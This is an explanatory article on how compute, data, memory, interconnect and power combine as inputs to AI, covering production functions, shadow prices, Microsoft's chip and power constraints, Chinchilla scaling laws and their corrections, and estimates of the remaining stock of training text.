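# Compute, data, memory and energy as inputs to AI: how they combine and which one limits progress

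## What are the inputs to AI, and when is one of them a bottleneck?

The inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) are the scarce resources that developers need to make and run AI systems: computation, training data, memory, the links between chips, and electric power. A modern AI model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by running the model over data and correcting its errors, and inference is the use of the finished model. Both happen on AI accelerators, which are chips that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. An input is a bottleneck, which economists call a binding constraint, when more of it would raise output now but more of the other inputs would add little or nothing.

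### The inputs and their units

| Input | Unit | What the unit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | FLOP | Floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic |
| Chip speed | FLOP/s | Operations per second |
| Data | Tokens | Words or pieces of words |
| Memory capacity | Bytes | How much a chip's memory holds |
| Memory bandwidth | Bytes per second | Traffic between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units |
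| Interconnect | Bytes per second | Traffic between chips |
| Power | Watts | The rate of electricity use |
| Energy | Watt-hours | Power multiplied by time |

Some of these units are totals and others are rates, and people often confuse the two. Chip speed multiplied by running time gives compute, just as power multiplied by time gives energy. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) for a full day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours. Memory also has both a capacity, which determines whether a model fits on a chip, and a bandwidth, which determines how quickly the model's parameters reach the arithmetic units. Current accelerators get both from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor.

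AI developers use compute to train a model's parameters, to run the finished model (inference), and to run research experiments that never become products. The boundaries between these uses are not sharp. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute that year as on training compute. The gap looks too wide to be measurement error alone, and the two figures are probably based on different definitions of an experiment and a training run.

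### From chips to compute, and from compute to capability

The inputs to AI combine in two layers. Chips, memory, links and power provide usable compute. Compute, data and algorithms then determine what the finished model can do.

The physical inputs to AI depend closely on one another. A chip needs power to run, and it does little while it waits for data from memory or other chips. A teaching calculator from Stanford University therefore lets usable supply grow only as fast as the slowest of its inputs. Its default growth rates are 45% a year for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth, 15% for energy capacity and 35% for interconnect, so energy is the limit. Its makers describe it as a toy, and it makes an important simplification by comparing only growth rates, when a bottleneck also depends on levels. If a region has twice the power its chips need, and that need grows by 45% a year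 while power grows by 15%, power runs short only after about three years.

In Cunningham and colleagues' graph of the capability layer, training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency feed into capability, while researchers, experimental compute, inference compute and existing AI models feed into better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so a method that halves this requirement has the same effect as doubling the hardware. By the group's figures, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

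Capability is hard to measure. Developers most often track prediction error, or loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as inputs grow, which is why it is used in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate error to model size, data and compute. But a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in useful skill, and losses on different texts are not comparable. Benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers, measure skill more directly, but they stop distinguishing between models that solve nearly every task, and a model may have seen the questions in training. Composite measures are meant to reduce these problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the time horizon from the research group METR is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that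 a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Cunningham and colleagues use both as examples and note that both have flaws. One difficulty is that the results depend on the units used to measure capability. They estimate that capability rises about 6.5% for each 1% increase in training compute, if capability is the exponential of the Epoch index. A different scale would give a different number for the same models.

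### How far one input can replace another

Economists describe the combination of inputs with a production function, a formula that takes quantities of inputs and gives a quantity of output. If two inputs X and Z work only in fixed proportions, output is the smaller of the two, min(X, Z), once both are in matching units. In the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = X^a · Z^(1−a), a 1% rise in X always raises output by about *a* per cent, however plentiful X already is. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function contains both as special cases:

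Y = (aX^ρ + (1−a)Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of X, and ρ sets how readily the inputs replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses ρ in a form that is easier to interpret. When X becomes 1% more expensive relative to Z, a cost-minimising producer cuts the ratio of X to Z by about σ per cent. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ goes to zero and the function approaches fixed proportions. As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches one and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfectly interchangeable. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

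Take *a* = ½ and start with one unit of each input, so that output is also one. Then hold Z still and raise X:

| σ | Output when X doubles | Output when X rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30.3 |
| Infinite | 1.50 | 50.5 |

Doubling X gives similar output whether σ is 0.5 or 2, but increasing it a hundredfold gives very different output. With σ = 0.5, output can't exceed 2 however much X grows. Small past changes in the mix of inputs are therefore weak evidence for forecasting what happens to AI when one input grows by orders of magnitude.

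"Elasticity" on its own usually means the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed, which is different from σ. At the table's starting point, this elasticity is one half for every σ above zero. After the hundredfold increase in X, it is about 0.01 if σ is 0.5, and about 0.91 if σ is 2. In the first case, Z is the bottleneck because X is so plentiful that adding more barely raises output.

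One way to estimate these quantities is to look at how firms divide their budgets. A firm that minimises costs buys each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same output. Cunningham and colleagues derive from this that, under constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If the firm chooses badly, we can still infer from the shares what it believes each input is worth. The inference fails when the firm can't buy as much as it wants at the going price, which is often the case during a shortage. Whitfill and Wu use related reasoning about relative prices to estimate σ for AI research, and get opposite answers from their two specifications.

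Amdahl's law, a much older result in computing, is also a CES function. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) gives the speedup from N processors as 1/((1−P) + P/N), where P is the share of the work that can be divided among them. With P at 0.9, ten processors make the job 5.3 times faster, a thousand make it 9.9 times faster, and no number makes it more than ten times faster. This is the CES formula with ρ = −1 and therefore σ = ½, because the times of successive stages add up. As one part of the work gets faster, the rest eventually takes up most of the total time.

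A single CES formula for three or more inputs assigns the same elasticity of substitution, σ, to every pair, which describes AI poorly. Chips and power are used in nearly fixed proportions, while compute and data may replace each other to some degree. Modellers therefore nest one CES function inside another. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) does this for a whole economy, combining labour with AI capital and then combining the result with physical capital. If the elasticity between labour and AI is 2, more AI raises wages only if the elasticity between their combination and physical capital exceeds about 0.67. Whether more of one input makes another more valuable can therefore depend on an elasticity in a different layer.

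### A worked example: chips without power

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips at a site with a power supply of 100 megawatts, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site can run about 71,400 of the chips, which leaves about 28,600 idle. Power is the binding constraint, because one more megawatt would let the company run about 714 more chips, while one more chip would sit idle.

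The shadow price of a limited input is the value of one more unit of it. For the company, another chip at this site has a shadow price of zero, whatever it costs to buy, because the site has no power to run it. Another megawatt would run 714 chips. If each chip brings in $2 an hour, that megawatt is worth about $1,430 an hour, so the company would be willing to pay many times the normal price of electricity.

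Shadow prices apply at the margin and can change abruptly. Once the site has 140 MW, every chip is running, so another megawatt is worth nothing and another chip is worth something again. Using less of the scarce input has the same effect as supplying more of it. If engineers cut each chip's draw by a tenth, to 1.26 kW, the site can run about 7,900 more chips, as many as 11 MW of new supply would have powered. Chips and electricity are also not quite in fixed proportions, because the operator could slow all 100,000 chips until each draws 1 kW. Slowed chips usually lose proportionally less speed than power, so total output may well rise.

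### Signs of a bottleneck, and how they mislead

Outsiders cannot observe shadow prices and have to infer them. The most direct sign that one input is scarce is an idle stock of another. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke on a podcast of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity to install all*. He named power as the biggest issue, but said he lacked "warm shells", which are data-centre buildings ready to take chips. More power stations alone would not solve a shortage of finished buildings near a power supply.

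In August 2026 the Guardian published an analysis of internal Microsoft documents that seems to show that chips, rather than power, are the constraint. According to Xataka's *Los hiperescaladores tienen miles de chips de IA sin sacar de la* (2026), the documents show about 2.2 million AI chips installed, while company statements suggest around 10 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity, enough for 6.4 million chips by outside estimates. Taken at face value, those numbers mean that about two-thirds of the power is idle.

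Estimates of idle capacity are doubtful when it is unclear how much capacity is ready for use. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, points out in Arab 48's *نقص الرقائق يثير تساؤلات بشأن توسع الشركات في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that a company can announce electrical capacity before the site can do any computing. Satellite images showed only part of a Wisconsin facility in operation after Nadella had said that it was working. Ren puts Microsoft's AI capacity in 2024 nearer 1.2 GW than the 5 GW given in an internal presentation, though he estimates that the 5 GW the company has added since could still require some four million chips. Microsoft says the newspaper's conclusions rest on false assumptions but does not identify them.

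Rising prices are easier to observe. AI demand for memory chips has pushed up costs across consumer electronics, and a company source quoted in Hindustan Times' *Microsoft's gaming strategy has misfired badly* says that input costs at Microsoft's games division rose by 50% within 50 days. All three makers of games consoles announced price increases. These increases are good evidence that memory is scarce, but weak evidence that it limits AI, since AI companies may be getting the memory they want by outbidding console makers. A dominant seller can also keep prices high without any physical shortage, and Whitfill and Wu note that the market for AI chips is not competitive because Nvidia holds a huge share of it.

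When sellers do not raise prices enough to balance supply and demand, buyers wait or someone decides who goes first. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft gives chips to Copilot, its own AI assistant, before customers of Azure, its cloud service. Azure customers face a real shortage, but for Microsoft as a whole, the priority could equally reflect a judgement about which business is worth more. Queues can also overstate demand, because a buyer who fears a long wait may place the same order with several suppliers and cancel all but one.

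Firms also redesign their products to use less of what is scarce. Microsoft has begun to install Maia 200, its own chip for inference, while still buying from Nvidia and AMD. TechRadar's *Just remember, you have to be ahead for all time to come* attributes such projects to limited supply from Nvidia, rising costs and long delays between ordering capacity and being able to use it. These motives are hard to separate from outside, since a company might design its own chip merely to pay a supplier less. And because a chip takes years to design, the shortage its designers expected may have passed by the time it ships. The same article reports that access to the latest hardware is scarce even inside Microsoft, whose chief executive had described having chips he could not plug in. A large firm can have both problems, with different chips, at different sites, or a few months apart.

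### Why scale and time change the answer

A spare chip is worth nothing at the 100 MW site, but it has value to the company if the company can move it to another site with power to spare. The constraint can differ at every scale. Inside one chip it may be memory bandwidth, and inside a large training run it may be the links between chips. A laboratory may be short of compute for experiments while the world is short of factories that make processors and memory. Money may limit one firm while production limits the industry. A single AI firm whose revenue grows can buy more chips without much effect on their price, as Cunningham and colleagues observe. When all firms spend more, most of the extra money goes into higher prices until factories expand.

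Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task, but the workload can also grow with the number of processors. Gustafson's law, which Lu presents alongside Amdahl's, covers this case and gives a speedup of (1−P) + P·N, where P is the share of the work that can run in parallel and N is the number of processors. If P is 0.9, a thousand processors can do about 900 times as much work as one in the same time, but they finish a fixed task only 9.9 times faster. The same hardware can therefore be much more useful for training a much larger model than for training today's model sooner.

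Most constraints loosen over time. Over an afternoon, the chips, power supply and software are all fixed, and σ is close to zero. Over months, a company can move chips between sites, slow them down to save power, or rewrite its software. Over years, it can put up buildings and order different chips, and its suppliers can build factories. The longer the period, the more a shortage acts as an extra cost rather than an absolute limit. In the meantime, lead times determine which input is the bottleneck, because inputs that arrive early have to wait for the rest. Arab 48 reports that Nadella plans to double Microsoft's data-centre footprint by the middle of 2027. If the buildings are finished on time but the chips don't keep up, some of the buildings will stand empty.

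## How do model size, data and compute combine in pretraining?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this with the next batch of text. Later stages of training adapt the model to conversation and to particular tasks.

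A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a large model trained on little text and a smaller one trained on more. To compare the options, the developer needs to know how much compute a training run uses and how the loss depends on model size and data.

### The arithmetic in a training run

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is matrix multiplication. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model with N parameters forward over one token costs about 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on the parameters, costs about twice as much, because each layer needs both the changes to its own parameters and the error signal for the layer before it. That makes 6N FLOP per token, and for D tokens of training text:

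C ≈ 6ND

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived an approximation for training compute: the number of FLOP is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of text the model reads at once. That work is small when the model's width (the number of values that represent each token) is well above a twelfth of the text length in tokens. It matters more for models that read very long documents.

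### The loss formula and the best split

The most widely used scaling law for pretraining comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from using a finite model, even a perfectly trained one. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from training runs.

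The best split of a compute budget follows from a comparison at the margin. Raising N by 1% lowers the loss by α per cent of the size term. With 6ND fixed, D has to fall by 1%, which raises the loss by β per cent of the data term. At the best split these effects cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) gives the best model size and amount of data for any budget:

N* = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D* = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

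If α and β are equal, model size and data both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. The part of the loss above E then falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α+β).

This formula is closely related to the CES function. When α = β, the elasticity of substitution between model size and data is 1/(1+α). In general, it is 2/(2+α+β) at the best split. With the constants below, it is about 0.74, so model size and data are gross complements, and each can replace the other only up to a limit.

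### Why the early advice was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a smooth power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting it, and larger models reached a given loss with fewer tokens. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model over five times larger but use less than twice as much text. Developers built accordingly, training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

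Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. When they trained each model size for four lengths and kept the lowest loss at every level of compute, the best size grew as C^0.50. When they trained models of many sizes at nine fixed budgets and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, the best size grew as C^0.49. Fitting the loss formula to all the runs gave C^0.46. They also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points more than Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb.

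Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. Kaplan's group had lowered it on the same long schedule for every run, so shorter runs ended before it had come down and had higher losses than necessary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives a similar explanation, but experiments have found that the schedule has little effect on the best split. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected the set-up step by step, over more than 900 runs on two collections of web text:

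| Set-up | Exponent of N*, OpenWebText2 | Exponent of N*, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for each token. Leaving it out of the count understates the arithmetic by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, was so long that small models needed extra tokens to get past it. The batch size was also too large for small models. All three errors distorted the results most for the smallest models and made the best model size appear to grow too quickly with compute.

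Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the difference between the two results mainly to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. Kaplan's count excludes embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song simulated a Chinchilla-type formula over Kaplan's range of model sizes, leaving out embeddings, and got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. The two explanations give different weights to the causes of Kaplan's error, but both support an exponent near one half, and in both the error came from extrapolating a trend in small models.

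### The refit of Chinchilla

Hoffmann's own constants had a fault too. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods and Chinchilla itself were near 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart, left out five outliers, and fitted the formula again:

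| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent of N* | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

Hoffmann's group confirmed that their code had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. This also explains why the published confidence interval for the exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. With the new constants, the best split of Chinchilla's budget is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the model DeepMind built.

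In the refitted formula, Gopher's size term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132, so 1% more text would have lowered the loss nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters. A balanced run could have reached the same loss with about half the compute. Better allocation therefore counts as algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much compute is saved by switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's. The saving depends on the compute budget because the two rules give different mixes at different scales.

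### What has held since

The advice to scale model size and data at about the same rate has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs with separate terms for model width and depth and got a data exponent of 0.34, close to the refitted β. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports almost the same five constants as Besiroglu and colleagues. Its value of E matches theirs to four decimal places, so it probably used the same runs. If so, it checks the fitting rather than replicating the experiment.

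The best number of tokens per parameter is much less certain. *Neural Scaling Universality* puts it at 60, plus or minus 38, for Pythia, a family of open research models. The estimate depends partly on which training runs are included. If every run in a study has a similar ratio of tokens to parameters, size and data rise together and the fit can't separate their effects. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the constant A for models trained on Wikipedia was 239 with one selection of runs and 4.26 million with another. The title of *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) refers to the Rashomon effect, the statistical term for very different models fitting the same data about equally well.

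Fitting parabolas at fixed budgets, as many large developers do, has its own bias. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the method gives slightly wrong answers even on noise-free data when α and β differ, because the true curve isn't a parabola. When they applied it to published runs for Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, and extrapolated to the largest model's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, it overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the loss formula. Yet the waste was only 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, because loss changes very little near the best split. In their simulations, the waste was 8% to 10% for models that combine text with sound or images, where the exponents differ more. So a developer who misjudges the ratio by half usually loses little, but Gopher, with about one token per parameter,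 was far enough from the optimum for the error to be expensive.

The formula may also be too simple. It adds the size and data terms, so it predicts that more text helps a small model as much as a large one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* calls the fit "relatively poor" and finds that the data exponent varies with model size, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. Kaplan's original formula let size and data interact, and *Skaling* (2026) combines this interaction with Chinchilla's exponents. On the full version of one large set of runs, the combined formula's error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. For the most distant extrapolations, which matter most for planning a much bigger run, its error was only slightly lower (2.32 against 2.46).

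### A worked example: ten times the compute

For a budget of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the best split under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues is 2.3 trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, or about 16 tokens per parameter. The size term is then 0.024, the data term is 0.023, and the predicted loss is 1.864.

With ten times the compute and unlimited text, the best model has 7.5 trillion parameters, trains on 110 trillion tokens and reaches a loss of 1.848. If the developer has only the original 36 trillion tokens and uses each of them once, all the extra compute has to go into making the model larger, which brings it to 23 trillion parameters. The size term falls to 0.011, the data term stays at 0.023, and the loss is 1.851. The last column of the table shows the increase in compute that would achieve the same loss as the fixed-data model if data could grow too.

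| Compute, relative to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Loss, data free to grow | Loss, data fixed | Equivalent increase with data free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.864 | 1.864 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.848 | 1.851 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 1.838 | 1.845 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 1.831 | 1.842 | 34 |
| No limit | 1.817 | 1.840 | 56 |

For the first tenfold increase, a larger model makes up for missing data fairly well. After that the returns shrink quickly, because no model, however large, can bring the loss below 1.840 with this amount of text. Even unlimited compute would lower the loss no further than a 56-fold increase in compute with matching data. More text can't fully replace a larger model either, since a model with fewer than about 340 billion parameters can't reach a loss of 1.864 on any amount of text.

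These figures are extrapolations, since the budget in the example is about 170,000 times the largest in Hoffmann's fixed-budget experiments. The standard error of E alone, 0.03, is larger than the gap between free and fixed data in any row of the table, but an error in E shifts all the losses by the same amount and doesn't change the gaps. The rows from a hundredfold upwards also imply less than one token per parameter. The outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues left out were in that region, and the formula fitted them badly.

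Small experiments confirm that loss has a floor when data is fixed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With standard settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it had begun to memorise its training text, an effect that the Chinchilla formula leaves out. When they penalised large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual, loss fell steadily with model size towards a limit of 3.43. The height of the floor therefore depends partly on the training method. Whether developers are near such a floor depends on how much text exists and how often they can reuse it.

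### Training beyond the optimum, and mixtures of experts

Chinchilla's rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. It does not account for the model's use after training, when each token that a model with N parameters reads or writes takes about 2N FLOP. A smaller model saves compute each time someone uses it, and it fits on cheaper hardware.

In the worked example, a model of half the size can reach the same loss of 1.864 if it trains on 2.5 times as much text. Training it takes 26% more compute, but it then needs half as much arithmetic per token. After processing about 56 trillion tokens for users, it has used less compute in total than the larger model. Developers of popular models therefore have good reason to train well beyond the compute optimum, and Kim and colleagues report that some models are trained on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter. According to Czech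 and colleagues, developers typically overtrain small and medium-sized models deliberately, but still often train the largest model in a family near the optimum. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and its training budget implies about 39 tokens per parameter.

Overtraining reduces the compute needed to run a model but requires more training data. It also makes a model's size a weaker indicator of its training compute than when GPT-3 and Gopher came out, because a small model may have been trained with more compute than a much larger one.

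A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active. It contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones a token passes through, and N in C ≈ 6ND has to be their number. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would need for the same tokens. The model has 20 training tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter, so Chinchilla's ratio doesn't carry over without a new fit.

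The inactive parameters still let the model store more than a dense model that uses the same compute per token, though they all take up memory. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which the advantage of adding experts shrank as models grew, but they note that it trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have understated the benefit. In the loss formula, the effective size of a mixture of experts probably lies between its active and total parameter counts, so researchers have added terms for the share of parameters that are active.

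### From loss to capability

Small differences in loss, like those in the worked example, can go with large differences in skill. Chinchilla scored over seven points higher than Gopher on MMLU, though its loss was only about 0.026 lower by the refitted formula.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared models' training compute with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions with four answer choices each. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored little or no better than random guessing, which gives 25%. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. At this rate, accuracy would rise from 25% to 100% after about six tenfold increases.

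The Capabilities Index has no such ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues take an elasticity of 6.5 from Epoch's work, which means that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to the index (6.5 × ln 10). They also cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which by itself would add 9 to 10 points a year. The index appears to rise almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the index's method, which assumes no link between compute and performance, so this relation isn't built in.

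The figure of 15 points is only a rough average. In the discussion in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff acknowledged that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Cunningham and colleagues note the same gap for models since 2024. Newer models also tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so Epoch AI has to separate the two contributions statistically. If it underestimates the contribution of algorithms, it overestimates that of compute. The separation is harder still if the value of better algorithms depends on scale, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold for small models. Compute spent on reinforcement learning after pretraining may follow a different relation, and developers have published little about it.

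The estimate also comes from a period when developers could expand their data along with their compute. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in compute with data fixed reduced the loss only as much as a 6.4-fold increase would if data could grow too. If pretraining affects capability only through the loss, the tenfold increase with data fixed would add about 12 points to the index instead of 15, and the shortfall would widen with every further increase in compute.

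## Is training data running out, and can compute make up for it?

Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold. If both trends continue, a compute-optimal training run will eventually need more text than people have written. Developers can reuse text, select it better, train in ways that extract more from it, or generate new text with a model. Most of these responses use extra compute, and experiments have begun to measure how much compute makes up for a given shortage of text.

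### How much public text there is

The standard estimate of the stock of web text comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They started with the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion (95% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion). They multiplied this by about 7,000 bytes, the amount of plain text on an average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and divided by about four bytes per token. Using a probability distribution for each quantity, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens.

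| Source | Median, trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | none given |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | none given |

The group estimated the effective stock by adjusting the raw stock for quality and repetition. It judged from filtering experiments that developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. Training on the same text several times then has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. The middle of both ranges gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the same research, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

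The size of Google's index is the least certain of these numbers. By the group's method, the index has stayed about the same size for a decade, although people keep adding pages to the web. The group allowed for growth of 0% to 10% a year, but even 10% matters little when the largest training sets grow 2.4-fold a year.

The 2022 version of the estimate put the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it up by 2024. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that repeating data during training does little harm raised it by another factor of two to five. The effective stock therefore depends on training methods as well as how much people have written, and better methods could raise it again.

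Other sources of human text would help less than their size suggests. Social media and private messages could delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and competing companies hold them. Paying for new text is possible only on a small scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

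### The budget at which text runs out

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, together with C ≈ 6ND, gives the amount of text that a compute-optimal run needs:

D = √(20C/6), or C = 0.3D²

For 400 trillion tokens, C is 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times the budget in the previous section's worked example. For 300 trillion tokens, it is 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Because C grows with the square of the number of tokens, the tenfold range in Epoch AI's estimate of the stock becomes a hundredfold range in compute, from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

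Villalobos and colleagues estimated when a single training run would use the whole effective stock of text, and their median year was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They averaged two projections of the largest training sets, one that continued the historical growth rate and one that derived the amount of text from expected compute. If developers train smaller models on more text, with five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, the date is about a year earlier.

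Published training sets have grown about as fast as the projection assumed. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A year later, Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion, according to the forum essay *Slowdown After 2028*. At 2.4-fold growth a year, 40 trillion tokens would become 300 trillion by the middle of 2027. But developers rarely say how many of their tokens are repeated or machine-written, so these sets may contain less human text than their token counts suggest.

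After a training run had used all the available text, larger models could still bring some progress, but only up to a limit. In the previous section's example, that limit was equivalent to a 56-fold increase in compute with data growing to match. Epoch AI put it at about 100-fold in a simple calculation with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens.

### Sparse models need more text

Mixture-of-experts models could bring the data limit closer. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained such models at fixed compute budgets and varied their sparsity, the share of experts that stay inactive for each token. As sparsity increased, the best model for a given budget had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so it trained on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at all five of its budgets.

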